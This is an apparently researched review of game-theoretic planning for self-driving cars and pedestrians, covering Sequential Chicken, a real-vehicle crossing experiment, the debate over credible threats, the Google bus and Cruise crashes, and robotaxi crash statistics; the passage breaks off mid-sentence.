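On most streets, pedestrians wait for cars even where the law gives them priority, because they have far more to lose from a collision and the driver may be drunk or distracted. Millard-Ball (2016), in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, argues that self-driving cars will remove this reason to wait. A pedestrian who knows that the car cannot be drunk or distracted and is programmed to obey the law can step out "with impunity". In the game of chicken, the best response to a car known always to yield is to go every time. Cyclists can do much the same by riding in the middle of the lane. Millard-Ball expects this to make self-driving cars slow in dense city centres and to shift some trips to walking and cycling.

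The argument applies only where the car has room to brake. A car that starts braking after half a second and slows at 8 metres per second squared needs about 19 metres to stop from 50 km/h and 8.5 metres from 30 km/h. It can hit anyone who steps out within that distance, however cautious its software is.

Michieli and Badia (2018), in *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, illustrate the argument with a numerical game in which a cyclist at a zebra crossing can tell self-driving cars from others. The self-driving car does best by stopping whatever the cyclist does, so the cyclist rides straight across. With a human driver, the game has two pure equilibria, and the cyclist waits in one of them. The authors chose the payoffs by hand, so the result follows from assuming a car that always stops and is not evidence about real cyclists.

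### What people do in front of driverless vehicles

Field evidence for the argument comes from driverless minibuses that ran for several weeks on commuter routes in La Rochelle, France, and Trikala, Greece. *Empirical game theory of pedestrian interaction for autonomous vehicles* (Camara, Romano and colleagues, 2018) reports that once local people learned that the minibuses stopped for any obstacle, pedestrians and drivers regularly pushed in front of them, some of the pedestrians for fun.

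Robotaxis give many more people the chance to learn to expect the car to yield. Waymo was deploying driverless cars in 15 US cities by August 2026, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). But its cars do not always yield. In one week in San Francisco, Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler recorded more than a dozen that failed to stop as he was crossing a street, according to Planetizen's *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians*.

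In one video, Fowler took one step from the kerb and stood still. According to Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop For Pedestrians In Crosswalks?*, Waymo says its cars look for signs that a person intends to cross, including forward motion. If so, this rewards boldness, because a pedestrian who keeps walking gets priority while one who hesitates may not. Fowler objected that California law requires cars to stop for anyone in a crosswalk.

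The cars' behavior has also changed. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymos Self Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) describes cars that used to let others go first at stop signs and are now impatient with pedestrians. These reports are all anecdotal, and none measures how often people step out in front of a robotaxi compared with an ordinary car.

Simulations and surveys give mixed evidence on whether pedestrians take more risks around self-driving cars. *Wait or cross?* (2026) reviews a virtual-reality study in which 60 people hesitated before crossing in front of self-driving cars, and an Australian survey in which 493 people were more willing to take risks in front of self-driving cars than in front of human drivers. The virtual-reality study also found a hazard missing from Millard-Ball's argument. When a self-driving car gave way in the near lane, people tended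 to accept shorter gaps in front of human-driven cars in the far lane.

### Sequential Chicken

Fox, Camara and colleagues (2018), in *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?*, proposed a model called Sequential Chicken for encounters like these. A car and a pedestrian approach a crossing point at right angles, each along a line of squares. Every turn, both choose at the same moment to move one square (slow) or two (fast). Slowing down is the only way to yield, because the model does not allow players to stop, steer or signal. They collide if both are in the last two squares, numbered 0 and 1, at the same time. (With only one such square, a fast player could jump over it.)

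Suppose the car is *y* squares from the crossing point and the pedestrian is *x* squares from it. One turn leads to one of four new positions:

| | Pedestrian slow | Pedestrian fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Car slow** | *V*(*y*−1, *x*−1) | *V*(*y*−1, *x*−2) |
| **Car fast** | *V*(*y*−2, *x*−1) | *V*(*y*−2, *x*−2) |

Each *V* is a pair of numbers giving the result each player can expect from that position onwards. *V*(*y*, *x*) is what the players get at the Nash equilibrium of this table. The equation is recursive, so a computer solves it by dynamic programming, starting at the crossing and working outwards.

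In the basic model, the players are identical and have no way to agree on who yields. Where they can, Fox and colleagues therefore discard the equilibria in which one player always gives way and use the mixed one.

A few steps by hand show how it works. Let a turn last one second, so that moving slowly for one turn costs half a second, and let a collision be as bad as a 3-second delay. Both players are three squares away. If both go fast, they collide in square 1. If both go slowly, they reach square 2, from which every pair of moves ends in a collision. They get past each other only if exactly one of them slows down. If *p* is the probability that the other player slows, the expected losses are

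fast: 3(1 − *p*)

slow: 0.5 + 3*p*

In the mixed equilibrium these are equal, so *p* = 0.42 and the expected loss is 1.75 seconds.

At five squares away, the players have more room. If both go fast, they land in the position just described, which costs each of them 1.75 seconds on average. If both slow down, each loses half a second and they are four squares away, where the same method gives an expected loss of 1.59. So

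1.75(1 − *p*) = 0.5 + 1.59*p*,

and *p* = 0.37. Repeating the calculation gives the chance that each player yields if both have gone fast until then:

| Squares from the crossing | Chance of yielding this turn |
|---|---|
| 9 | 17% |
| 7 | 26% |
| 5 | 37% |
| 3 | 42% |

Going fast from nine squares away carries little risk, because there is still time to yield later. The players have fewer chances to yield as they get closer, so they yield more often. But neither can yield every time, because the other would then always go fast. At three squares, both yielding is as disastrous as both going fast, so the probability of yielding approaches one half as the penalty for a collision rises.

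Some risk of collision always remains. Starting from nine squares, these two players collide 11% of the time. If a collision is as bad for them as a 100-second delay, they yield earlier and collide 3% of the time. Both figures are high partly because the model doesn't let either player stop.

### A real vehicle and 27 pedestrians

Early tests of the model used pairs of people instead of cars. Camara, Romano and colleagues had 16 people play it as a board game, and the players cared more about saving time than about avoiding collisions. They collided more often when the winner received two chocolates and the loser one. Camara, Cosar and colleagues, in *Towards pedestrian-AV interaction*, then had 18 people walk between squares on a floor. They behaved as if a collision were only as bad as losing two-thirds of a turn. In *Continuous Game Theory Pedestrian Modelling Method for Autonomous Vehicles*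 (Camara, Cosar and colleagues, 2020), people walked freely and the figure was half a turn. We can infer little about traffic from these values, because bumping into a colleague in a laboratory does little harm.

Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, ran the first test with a real self-driving vehicle and human subjects. Their vehicle carries one passenger and has a top speed of 0.2 metres per second. A camera tracked the pedestrian. Every half second, the software checked whether the vehicle and pedestrian would reach the crossing point at about the same time. If so, it picked fast or slow at random with the equilibrium probabilities. It counted a collision as equivalent to a 100-second delay.

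Each of 27 people made 20 crossings. To match the vehicle's pace, they had to step on every floor tile, which slowed them to less than a third of normal walking speed. The passenger could cut the motors by releasing a handheld switch. The printed instructions covered this and the rule that, after such a stop, the pedestrian would count as "dead" and the crossing as failed.

Of the 5,773 data points, 572 were conflicts to which the game model applied. Pedestrians eventually won 57% of these and the vehicle 43%. The passenger made three emergency stops. All the pedestrians involved said afterwards that they had been deliberately testing the passenger and would have been less aggressive without the switch.

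The experimenter started the vehicle closer to the crossing point after each crossing the pedestrian won, and further away after each one the pedestrian lost. This produced plenty of conflicts but also pushed the results towards an even split, so the 57% does not show who would win on a street.

The pedestrians' chance of having yielded rose from about zero at 4 metres from the crossing point to almost 100% close to it, as the model predicts. The best fit came from a collision cost of just 3 seconds, whereas Soni and Fox would expect a real collision to be worth millions. They offer several reasons:

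- The vehicle was too slow to hurt anyone.
- People trusted the passenger to stop it.
- The model charges the same penalty whenever both players are in the collision area, so the 3 seconds may partly measure the discomfort of having a vehicle come very close.

The experiment cannot separate these explanations. *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* (Camara and Fox, 2022) reports that an earlier virtual-reality version, in which the car could hit people without harming them, produced an almost unlimited collision cost. The real-vehicle results therefore support the model's general shape much better than any particular collision cost.

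Even the shape of the curve is uncertain at close range. The model predicts that pedestrians within a metre of the crossing point will yield about half the time, but nearly all of them yielded. Soni and Fox note that the model does not allow anyone to stop, and that people may freeze when a vehicle gets too close. They did not fit a rival model, and a simple habit of slowing down more often as the vehicle gets nearer might produce a similar curve.

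The experiment also did not test Millard-Ball's argument, because no group faced a vehicle that always yielded. The instructions said that the vehicle would sometimes try to pass in front, "like a human driver". Comparing how people respond over many crossings to a vehicle that always yields and to one that occasionally does not would show whether people exploit the first, and whether the occasional refusal prevents it.

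### Should a car keep a credible threat?

Fox and colleagues found that if a car can signal only through its position, the best strategies for both the car and the pedestrian must include some chance of allowing a collision. Camara and Fox suggest that self-driving cars may therefore need a credible threat, meaning a real chance that a pedestrian who steps out will suffer some penalty. They call it unethical to provoke occasional crashes, and look for milder penalties.

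How large the threat must be depends on how bad people think a collision would be. Suppose stepping out saves a pedestrian 5 seconds. If they consider a collision as bad as losing a million seconds, a 1 in 200,000 chance of being hit is enough to make waiting the better choice. If they consider it only as bad as losing 3 seconds, the figure from the experiment, even the certainty of being hit would not be enough. Nobody could learn a risk of 1 in 200,000 from their own crossings, so the operator would have to announce it or let news of collisions spread.

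Now suppose a fleet has a million such encounters a day, and one pedestrian in ten steps out anyway. The other 900,000 wait, which saves the cars' passengers 5 seconds each, or 1,250 hours a day in total. The fleet also hits somebody every other day. These numbers are invented, but with real ones it would still be passengers who save time and pedestrians who get hurt.

Many of those injured would be people whom no threat could deter, such as toddlers, who cannot weigh a small risk of collision against saving a few seconds, and adults who have not seen the car. *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley* (Maxwell, September 2026) reported that a robotaxi had stopped within 13 feet (4 metres) of a two-year-old who fell in a San Francisco crosswalk. Waymo said the car would not have hit her.

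A programmed threat would also undercut one of the main arguments for robotaxis, their safety. *Waymo robotaxis are safer than human drivers* (2025), by the San Francisco advocacy group GrowSF, cites a Waymo study that found 92% fewer crashes injuring pedestrians.

Camara and Fox, who are engineers, warn that a court might treat a death caused by a deliberate programming choice as premeditated, and so as murder instead of manslaughter. They know of almost no precedent for a civilian machine designed to harm members of the public, even to benefit a larger number of people. The UK Law Commission has considered their model in its work on self-driving vehicles. The legal status of smaller penalties is also unclear.

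The basic model also assigns both players the same loss from a collision, although a pedestrian has much more to lose than a car. When the losses are unequal, Camara and Fox write that the weaker player yields more often, while Soni and Fox write that the pedestrian's probability of yielding stays the same and the car yields less. In an ordinary mixed equilibrium, by contrast, the car yields more often the more the pedestrian has to lose. The car's behavior therefore depends on how the solver picks an equilibrium, which is a weak basis for deciding how often to endanger someone.

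### Milder ways to discourage stepping out

The same equations work if the car imposes frequent small penalties instead of a rare, terrible one. Camara and Fox mention horns and jets of water, but they propose making pushy pedestrians uncomfortable by entering their personal space, which the anthropologist Edward Hall said extends about 1.2 metres.

Camara and Fox also work out when a pedestrian has to trust the car. At 30 km/h, a collision is unavoidable once the car is within about 8.5 metres. A pedestrian needs 1.4 seconds to walk clear of a car 2 metres wide, and the car travels about 12 metres in that time. If the car is further away than that, the pedestrian can escape without help. Between 8.5 and 12 metres, only the car can prevent a collision, by braking, so a car that brakes late can frighten people without touching them.

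Entering someone's personal space without touching them leaves little room for mistakes. At walking pace, a car with a half-second delay before braking stops in about 0.8 metres, which is short enough to avoid contact. At 20 km/h it needs 4.7 metres. The method therefore suits delivery robots and slow-moving cars, but it would still frighten people who had done nothing wrong.

Some self-driving cars already creep forward, which signals that they are about to go while keeping their stopping distance short. WDEF's *Driverless Taxis Display Human-Like Behaviors on San Francisco Streets* describes a Waymo car edging forward before a pedestrian had finished crossing, and Waymo says it aims for assertiveness to make its cars more predictable. In *Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions* (2026), simulated pedestrians yielded more often when a car kept accelerating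 at close range, but a real car that did this would no longer have enough room to stop.

Displays on the outside of the car could show what it plans to do without threatening pedestrians. *Not all explicit cues help communicate* (2024) describes an experiment in which flashing pedestrian icons meant that the car would stop and a flashing vehicle icon meant that it would not. Such signals can prevent situations in which the car and the pedestrian each wait for the other. They do not solve Millard-Ball's problem, because a pedestrian who knows that the car will brake anyway can ignore the display.

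Enforcement deters people from crossing with a legal penalty instead of the danger of being hit. Michieli and Badia added a fine of 15 points to their zebra-crossing game, and the equilibrium reversed, so that the cyclist waited and the car went. Riding across in front of a stopping car was originally worth 20 points to the cyclist, and waiting was worth 3. The fine cuts the 20 to 5, which is still more than 3. The result changed because they also raised the value of waiting to 15. They assumed, too, that every offender is fined. If the original payoffs stayed the same and only one offender in ten was fined, the fine would have to exceed 170 points to make waiting the better choice.

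Robotaxis carry enough cameras to catch many jaywalkers. Changing Lanes' *Robotaxis Have a Bullying Problem* considers automatic fines based on licence plates or face recognition and concludes that no Western city would accept the political risk. Several places have decriminalised jaywalking, including Virginia in 2020, California in 2023 and New York City in 2024. Fines also wouldn't help at marked crosswalks, where pedestrians usually have right of way.

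Millard-Ball suggests that planners could keep traffic moving by removing crosswalks and fencing off pavements. They could instead accept the pedestrians' advantage, redesign busy streets for people on foot and move passenger drop-offs to the edge of commercial districts.

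## What goes wrong when people depart from the model

When a planner counts on another driver to react, part of the safety margin depends on that driver. If the driver does not react as the model predicts, that part of the margin can disappear. The result may be a crash, a standoff, or a sudden stop that surprises the driver behind.

### Six drivers at one crossing

In the crossing game, car A aims to arrive 2 seconds after car B. It delays by 1.6 seconds if its planner assumes B won't react, by 0.89 seconds in the Nash equilibrium and by 0.28 seconds as the leader. The table gives the resulting gap, in seconds, for six drivers of car B. A negative number means A arrives first.

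| What B's driver does | A expected no reaction | A used the Nash equilibrium | A planned as leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the best response, with a weight of 4 on the gap | 1.92 | 1.78 | 1.66 |
| Makes the best response, with a weight of 1 | 1.80 | 1.44 | 1.14 |
| Plans as leader too | 1.88 | 1.16 | 0.55 |
| Has not seen A and holds speed | 1.60 | 0.89 | 0.28 |
| Loses half a second reading a road sign | 1.10 | 0.39 | −0.22 |
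| Decides to go second | 0.71 | 0 | −0.61 |

If each car is 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide, B needs about 0.6 seconds at 10 metres per second to clear A's path. If the gap is shorter than that, the cars collide unless one of them brakes or swerves.

The driver with a weight of 1 is a case where A's planner has the wrong costs. This driver cares less about the gap than the planner assumed but still helps to create it, so the error has a moderate effect.

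Getting the order of moves wrong is worse. If both cars plan as leaders, each shifts its arrival by only 0.28 seconds and leaves the rest to the other. If both plan as followers, each shifts by 1.38 seconds and the gap grows to 2.76 seconds, which is safe but wasteful. Le Cleac'h and colleagues point out that if collision avoidance is a strict shared rule and each player's cost covers only its own movements, an open-loop leader ignores the rule and the follower has to adapt. In the crossing game, A would not slow down at all, and B would have to arrive the full 2 seconds earlier. From 60 metres away, that means averaging 54 km/h instead of 36.

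The driver who slows down to read the road sign is not optimising anything in the game. No weight on the gap would explain slowing down here, because doing so makes the gap worse for both cars.

The last driver is as rational as the first but expects a different equilibrium, in which A crosses first. If A's planner uses the Nash equilibrium with B first, both cars delay by 0.89 seconds and again arrive together. It is more dangerous if each driver plans to go first, because both cars then arrive 0.89 seconds early, again together, but at an average of 42 km/h.

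At first, a driver who has not seen A looks the same as one who plans as leader, but only the leader is likely to brake if A keeps coming.

A real planner would detect that B was not reacting and plan again, but most of the benefit comes from changing its model of B rather than from solving the same game again. In the two-stage version of the game, suppose A starts with the open-loop Nash plan, B does nothing, and A solves the game again at the halfway point. If the planner still models B as doing its share from then on, and B does not, the final gap is 1.15 seconds. If it instead models B as not reacting, the final gap is 1.69 seconds.

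### Two equilibria, one road

Better knowledge of the other driver would correct wrong assumptions about that driver's objectives, but it does not settle who goes first. *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (2026) studies two vehicles in a tight space that know where each other wants to go but must still pick the same one of several Nash equilibria. *Reliable Intersection Control in Non-cooperative Environments* (2018) notes that different equilibria in its two-car intersection game favour different cars, so the actions the cars take may not form an equilibrium.

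Self-interest makes this failure likely. In *A Non-Cooperative Game Approach to Autonomous Racing* (2017), a game between two cars has two equilibria, and neither is better for both cars. If each car assumes that the equilibrium that gives it the most progress will occur, they collide. The paper proposes a rule, agreed before the race, that selects the equilibrium that is best for the car in front.

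*Effective Game-Theoretic Motion Planning via Nested Search* (2025) tested the same problem on simulated scale-model cars. Its planner can search the whole range of manoeuvres and return the equilibrium that best suits a chosen objective. When the cars followed fixed paths from different equilibria, they collided in most cases. When each car instead solved the game again at every step and chose the equilibrium best for itself, the cars still collided in almost all scenarios, including a highway merge and an overtaking manoeuvre with oncoming traffic. They avoided collisions only in simple situations, such as a race track where they started far apart.

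The nested-search result seems to contradict that of Le Cleac'h and colleagues, whose cars still disagreed in only two of 100 runs after replanning. Differences in setup probably explain this. Their solver tends to stay near its starting guess, and a disagreement can end when one equilibrium stops being possible, for instance because it would take a car off the road. In the nested-search test, each car returned to its own preferred equilibrium every time, and each step committed it for a full second. In Le Cleac'h and colleagues' two failures, too, each car's plan stayed fairly constant.

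Even a car that picks the right equilibrium may leave no room for a mistake. Lanzetti, Fricker and colleagues (2025), in *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport*, describe a car approaching a father and daughter at the roadside. The car can maintain its speed, slow down or stop, and the family can wait or cross. The car prefers the equilibrium in which it maintains its speed and the family waits. If the family crosses anyway, the payoffs are −50 for the car and −100 for the family.

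Slowing down a little while the family waits would protect everyone with little downside, but it is not a Nash equilibrium, because a car that is certain the family will wait does better by keeping its speed. If both sides instead prepare for the worst, the car stops and the family keeps waiting.

### What a small disagreement can cost

Ferguson, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Game-to-Real Gap*, propose a measure of the harm that a wrong game does to the player using it:

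game-to-real gap = *J*ᵢ(*u*°) − *J*ᵢ(*u*⁽ⁱ⁾).

Here *u*⁽ⁱ⁾ is what player *i*'s own game predicts everyone will do. Each player carries out its own part of its prediction, and *u*° is the resulting combination. The gap is the player's actual cost minus its expected cost. If B does not react in the crossing game, the Nash planner has an expected cost of 0.99 and an actual cost of 5.73, a gap of 4.74. The leader has an expected cost of 0.55 and an actual cost of 11.97. For the planner that expected no reaction, both costs are 3.20.

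Their theory covers quadratic network games, in which player *i* has the cost

½*u*ᵢ² − *u*ᵢ(Σ *P*ᵢⱼ*u*ⱼ + *ε*ᵢ).

*P*ᵢⱼ measures how strongly player *j*'s action affects player *i*'s best choice, and *ε*ᵢ is an outside influence on player *i*. The interactions are assumed to be weak enough that every player's version of the game has exactly one equilibrium. The players choose once and cannot revise their choices.

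Ferguson and colleagues prove that the gap has no general upper limit. However small the allowed disagreement between the players' games, and however large a gap one picks, there is a game of this kind in which every player's gap is larger. This is true whether the players disagree about the outside influences or about the interactions.

In any particular game, though, the difference between the expected and actual outcomes has a limit, which shrinks in proportion to the disagreement. The limit is large when each reaction is only slightly smaller than the one that prompted it. The crossing game, whose best responses have the same linear form, shows why. A's best response is *a* = 1.6 − 0.8*b*, where 1.6 is the delay in seconds that A would choose if B did nothing. Suppose A's planner puts this number at 1.55 for A and 1.65 for B, while B's driver puts it at 1.65 for A and 1.55 for B. Each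 expects to adjust by 0.64 seconds and the other to adjust by 1.14, leaving 1.78 seconds between them. Both then adjust by 0.64, which leaves 1.28 seconds, so a disagreement of 0.1 seconds has reduced the time between them by 0.5 seconds.

The loss grows as the players put more weight on the gap. If the weight is 99 instead of 4, each player makes up 99% of any shortfall, and the same disagreement would shift each plan by 5 seconds, which no car could carry out. Disagreement about the size of the gap does far less harm than disagreement about who should make it.

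With more players, a mistake about a less central player can matter more than one about the most central player. In a ten-player example, Ferguson and colleagues gave one player a wrong idea of the outside influence on another. The misinformed player's cost exceeded its prediction by 3.11 when the mistake concerned the most central player in the network, and by 3.78 when it concerned a less central one.

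These results limit cost but do not directly show whether cars will collide. A cost of 5.73 in the crossing game corresponds to a narrow miss, but the theory does not specify the cost at which two cars touch. The theory also leaves out disputes over who goes first, because it covers only games with a single equilibrium.

### Controllers that do not settle

Cars that replan repeatedly can correct some errors but repeat others. In *Stability Despite Misalignment*, Yıldırım, Collins and Ferguson (2026) study controllers that use a game for receding-horizon planning. Each controller has the correct cost function for itself and the correct model of how the system moves, but the wrong cost function for the other controller.

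In their first example, two controllers act on a number *x* that should return to zero. Left alone, it shrinks to 0.8 of its value at each step. If both controllers use the first one's game, it shrinks to 0.712, and if both use the second one's, to 0.730. When each uses its own game, the actions add 0.212*x* and 0.266*x*, so that

*x*(*t*+1) = (0.8 + 0.212 + 0.266)*x*(*t*) = 1.278*x*(*t*).

The value of *x* starts at 1 and passes 11 after ten steps. The first controller pushes *x* away from zero because its game wrongly predicts that the second will subtract 0.300*x*, and the second controller's game has the matching error about the first. Both controllers predict at every step that *x* will shrink, but it grows until their limits hold it near 309.

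Yıldırım and colleagues also give a condition that rules this out, a single matrix inequality covering all the controllers together, which an engineer can check with standard software. If it holds, the system settles at the same state from any starting point, even though the controllers assume the wrong games. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In an example with two competing firms, the researchers varied the error in each firm's model of its rival from 0 (correct) to 1 (badly wrong). The condition guaranteed that the market would settle for errors up to 0.48, but the equilibrium did not become unstable until about 0.84.

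The guarantee would be hard to apply to two cars at a merge. It requires linear motion, a unique equilibrium in each game, limited controls and a system that settles when nobody acts. The usual model of a car's position and speed fails the last requirement, because a moving car keeps going when nobody controls it. The games also place no limits on the state, so they cannot include a rule such as "stay 2 metres apart", and the cars could collide before the system settles.

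### Google's car and the bus

On 14 February 2016, a car from Google's self-driving project, now Waymo, hit the side of a bus in Mountain View, California. Waymo's *Scenes from the streets* (2016) gives the project's account. The car had pulled to the right edge of a wide lane to turn right, as human drivers do to let others pass. Sandbags around a storm drain blocked its way, and it stopped. After some vehicles passed, it began to angle back towards the centre of the lane. It had detected the bus approaching from behind, but predicted that the bus would yield because the car was ahead.

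The test driver, watching the bus in the mirror, expected the same. According to the crash report quoted by Live Science, the vehicles made contact about three seconds later, with the car moving at under 2 mph (3 km/h) and the bus at about 15 mph (24 km/h). Nobody reported an injury. Crowe (2016), in *Watch Google's Self-Driving Car Hit a Bus*, calls this the first accident caused by a Google car in autonomous mode.

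If the bus kept a steady speed, it was about 20 metres back when the test driver judged that it would give way. A bus driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared, needs about 21 metres to stop from that speed. The bus driver could therefore have yielded, but only by starting to respond almost at once to a car that was barely moving.

Google did not explain in its account how the planner worked. It may have solved a game or used a forecast with a rule that vehicles behind give way. Either way, the plan relied on the bus yielding, and the bus did not yield. Google accepted some of the responsibility, reviewed the crash and thousands of variations in a simulator, and changed the software to treat buses and other large vehicles as less likely to yield. In the crossing game, this amounts to correcting the model's estimate of the bus driver's payoffs.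 Google also imagined that the bus driver had assumed the car would stay put. If so, the car and the driver were acting on different equilibria, and a new estimate of how often buses yield would only partly address the problem.

### Cruise's left turn

On 3 June 2022, a driverless car operated by Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, was in a crash that involved a different kind of mistake. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), the car was turning left across oncoming traffic. An oncoming vehicle was travelling at about 40 mph (64 km/h) in a lane reserved for buses and right turns, where the limit was 25 mph (40 km/h). Cruise's software predicted that this vehicle would turn right, into the path of the Cruise car.

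A safety feature called the reflexive planner then braked hard to avoid a head-on collision, which left the Cruise car in the middle of its turn. The other vehicle moved out of the turning lane, went straight and hit the right rear of the Cruise car. The police said the other driver was most at fault.

The prediction was reasonable given the other vehicle's lane, but the driver did not follow the lane's rules. The software was wrong about where the driver was going, which a game-theoretic model treats as part of a player's objective. The car then stopped, which is usually the safe response to uncertainty, but it stopped in the other vehicle's path. The report does not say how the main planner chose the turn or whether it modelled the other driver's reactions, so the crash is evidence about acting on a wrong prediction, not about game-theoretic planning in particular.

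Cruise switched off such left turns and shrank its operating area until a software update on 6 July. It says the new software would have chosen a path that avoided the crash. Cruise recalled 80 vehicles in August. Its *Equipment Recall Report* (2022), the original filing, adds that the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, had suggested informing the public through a recall notice.

According to Cruise, this was the only such incident in more than 123,560 driverless left turns of this kind. One event is too few to estimate the rate precisely, and the 95% confidence interval extends as high as about one in 22,000.

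### Braking that surprises the driver behind

A planner can also underestimate how much other road users will cooperate. It may then find no path that meets its safety limits, which is called the freezing robot problem, and the car can stop and hold up the traffic behind it.

Hard braking shifts risk to the driver behind. Suppose a robotaxi travelling at 10 metres per second brakes for a danger that is not there, and a driver 10 metres behind at the same speed takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard. The driver covers 15 metres before starting to brake, which is 5 metres more than the gap.

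Cruise recalled all 1,194 of its US cars for unexpected braking. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* (2024) lists three possible causes: a wrong prediction of where a vehicle or cyclist close behind was about to go, sensors that became less precise at close range, and a mistaken response to something ahead. NHTSA had opened its investigation after three reports of rear-end collisions, all with a safety driver in the car, and eventually counted 7,632 incidents, with 10 crashes and four injuries. NHTSA had also investigated Cruise cars that became stuck, and found no crashes associated with inappropriate stopping, according to ABC News' *US closes one of 2 probes into behavior of GM Cruise*.

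Cruise told the regulator that its cars braked unexpectedly far less often than human drivers do. Even if that is true, a following driver may find it harder to anticipate a stop with no visible cause.

### Why testing can hide the fault

These failures are rare on the road, so developers rely on simulation to find them. Rahmani and colleagues note that popular traffic simulators usually either replay recorded trajectories or have the other vehicles follow simple rules.

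Recorded traffic cannot react to the planner being tested. If a recording shows B holding its speed, a leader planner will arrive 0.28 seconds behind it and fail the test, although the real driver might have made room. Conversely, if the recorded driver sped up to get away from a third car, the planner gets the gap it wanted and appears to have influenced B. A recorded vehicle will drive into the back of an ego vehicle that brakes without reason, and the tester cannot tell whether a real driver would have stopped in time.

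Someone has to decide how simulated drivers react. If the simulator's version of B always makes the best response with a weight of 4, the leader planner gets its 1.66-second gap in every run. The test is circular because it relies on the same assumption about people as the planner. If one real driver in 1,000 has not seen the car, the car would meet about ten such drivers over 10,000 crossings and would crash each time unless somebody braked. The simulator would not show any of these encounters.

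In the nested-search experiment, cars began to collide once each chose its own equilibrium, even though they still used the same solver and the same model of motion. The assumption that all the cars would choose the same equilibrium had hidden this problem.

The same doubt applies to fixes. Google checked its crash in a simulator, where the result depends on how the simulated bus responds to the car. Cruise did not explain in its report how it established that its new software would have avoided its own crash.

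### What robotaxi crash rates can show

Data on real crashes avoid the circularity because they involve real people. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers. Waymo's cars covered about 50 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin during the study, which ended in December 2024. The researchers excluded motorways, read the description of each robotaxi incident and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police.

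| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |
| Side-on or at an angle | 23 | 0.46 | 1.18 | 61% lower |
| Struck from behind (two vehicles) | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 40% lower |
| Struck the vehicle in front (two vehicles) | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 91% lower |
| With a cyclist | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 19% higher |

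The overall difference is far too large to be chance. The last row is based on three crashes, and the data would fit anything from a rate 62% lower to one almost four times as high. The lower rate of being struck from behind could also be chance. Crash rates ranged from 76% lower in Phoenix to 3% higher in Austin, where Waymo's cars had only two crashes. Crashes with injuries were 81% less frequent, partly because about half of the Waymo cars that crashed had nobody inside. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president says the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

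The total does not measure how often Waymo's software misjudges another person. In 28 of the 64 crashes, the Waymo car was standing still. The figures for human drivers include crashes by drunk, tired and distracted people, so a robotaxi could do much better overall and still be worse at negotiating a merge. Side-on and angled crashes most resemble the crossing game, but they also include crashes such as those caused by a driver running a red light.

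Judgments about fault do not identify these errors either. Teoh and colleagues considered the Waymo car the main contributor in 5 of the 64 crashes and possibly in another 5. A researcher could reasonably blame the speeding driver for Cruise's left-turn crash, yet Cruise reported that its software had predicted the wrong movement.

Many interaction errors never become crashes, because the other person brakes or both sides wait. Smart Cities Dive mentions Waymo cars passing stopped school buses and getting in the way of emergency vehicles, which crash rates usually don't capture. The study's data also end before The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Waymo's cars had become more assertive. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a study by Waymo researchers, covers slightly more driving, 56.7 million miles, and sorts crashes into 11 types,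 but it also measures only crashes, not misjudged encounters.

Calculating a rate of interaction errors would require counting encounters, such as contested merges or left turns across traffic, and recording how often the other person did something the software had not predicted. Cruise's recall report gave a count of left turns for one crash, but Waymo's published mileage does not include a count of encounters.

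## Planning that stays safe when people do not respond as expected

In the crossing game, a planner that relies on car B's driver to speed up can leave car A with too small a gap if the driver doesn't. Some safeguards keep the game but make the planner rely on it less. Others drop the game and have the planner prepare for the worst the driver could do.

### Losing confidence in the model

A planner can measure how well its model describes a particular person during an encounter. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) does this with *β*, the confidence coefficient in the quantal response formula. A low *β* may mean the person is erratic, or the model leaves something out, such as a spill on the floor that the person is walking around. The planner does not have to find out which, because in either case its forecast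 should cover a wider area.

After each observed action *u*, the planner applies Bayes' rule:

new probability of *β* ∝ *P*(*u* | *β*) × old probability of *β*.

About ten candidate values of *β* are enough, which keeps the update fast. In an example with just two values, a person choosing between two options, one better by 2 points, picks the better one 88% of the time if *β* = 1 and 55% of the time if *β* = 0.1. If the planner starts out 90% sure that *β* = 1, its confidence drops to 70% after the person picks the worse option once, 39% after the second time and 14% after the third. Over those three choices, the predicted chance that the person will pick the better option next falls from 85% to 60%.

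Between observations, the planner moves the probabilities slightly back towards equal. Old evidence then counts for less, so confidence can return once the person behaves predictably again.

Fisac and colleagues demonstrated the method with a small drone flying around a walking person. The drone may follow a path only if the predicted chance of a collision is at most 1%, after allowing for the furthest the drone could stray from the path. This guarantee is only as reliable as the predictions. A 1% limit is also far too high for a car. If each of Cruise's 123,560 left turns had carried a 1% risk, about 1,200 would have ended in a collision.

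The drone's model assumes that the person will not react to the drone at all. That is a cautious choice for a drone that can fly around people, but in a dense merge it would bring back the problems of predict-then-plan. *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) applies the same idea to a game. The robot estimates how rational the person is and how much the two are influencing each other, which indicates how closely the person is following the game model. BIBeR's confidence level serves a similar purpose.

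The crossing game shows what doubt costs. Suppose A's planner gives B's Nash adjustment of 0.89 seconds only a 50% chance of happening. A minimises

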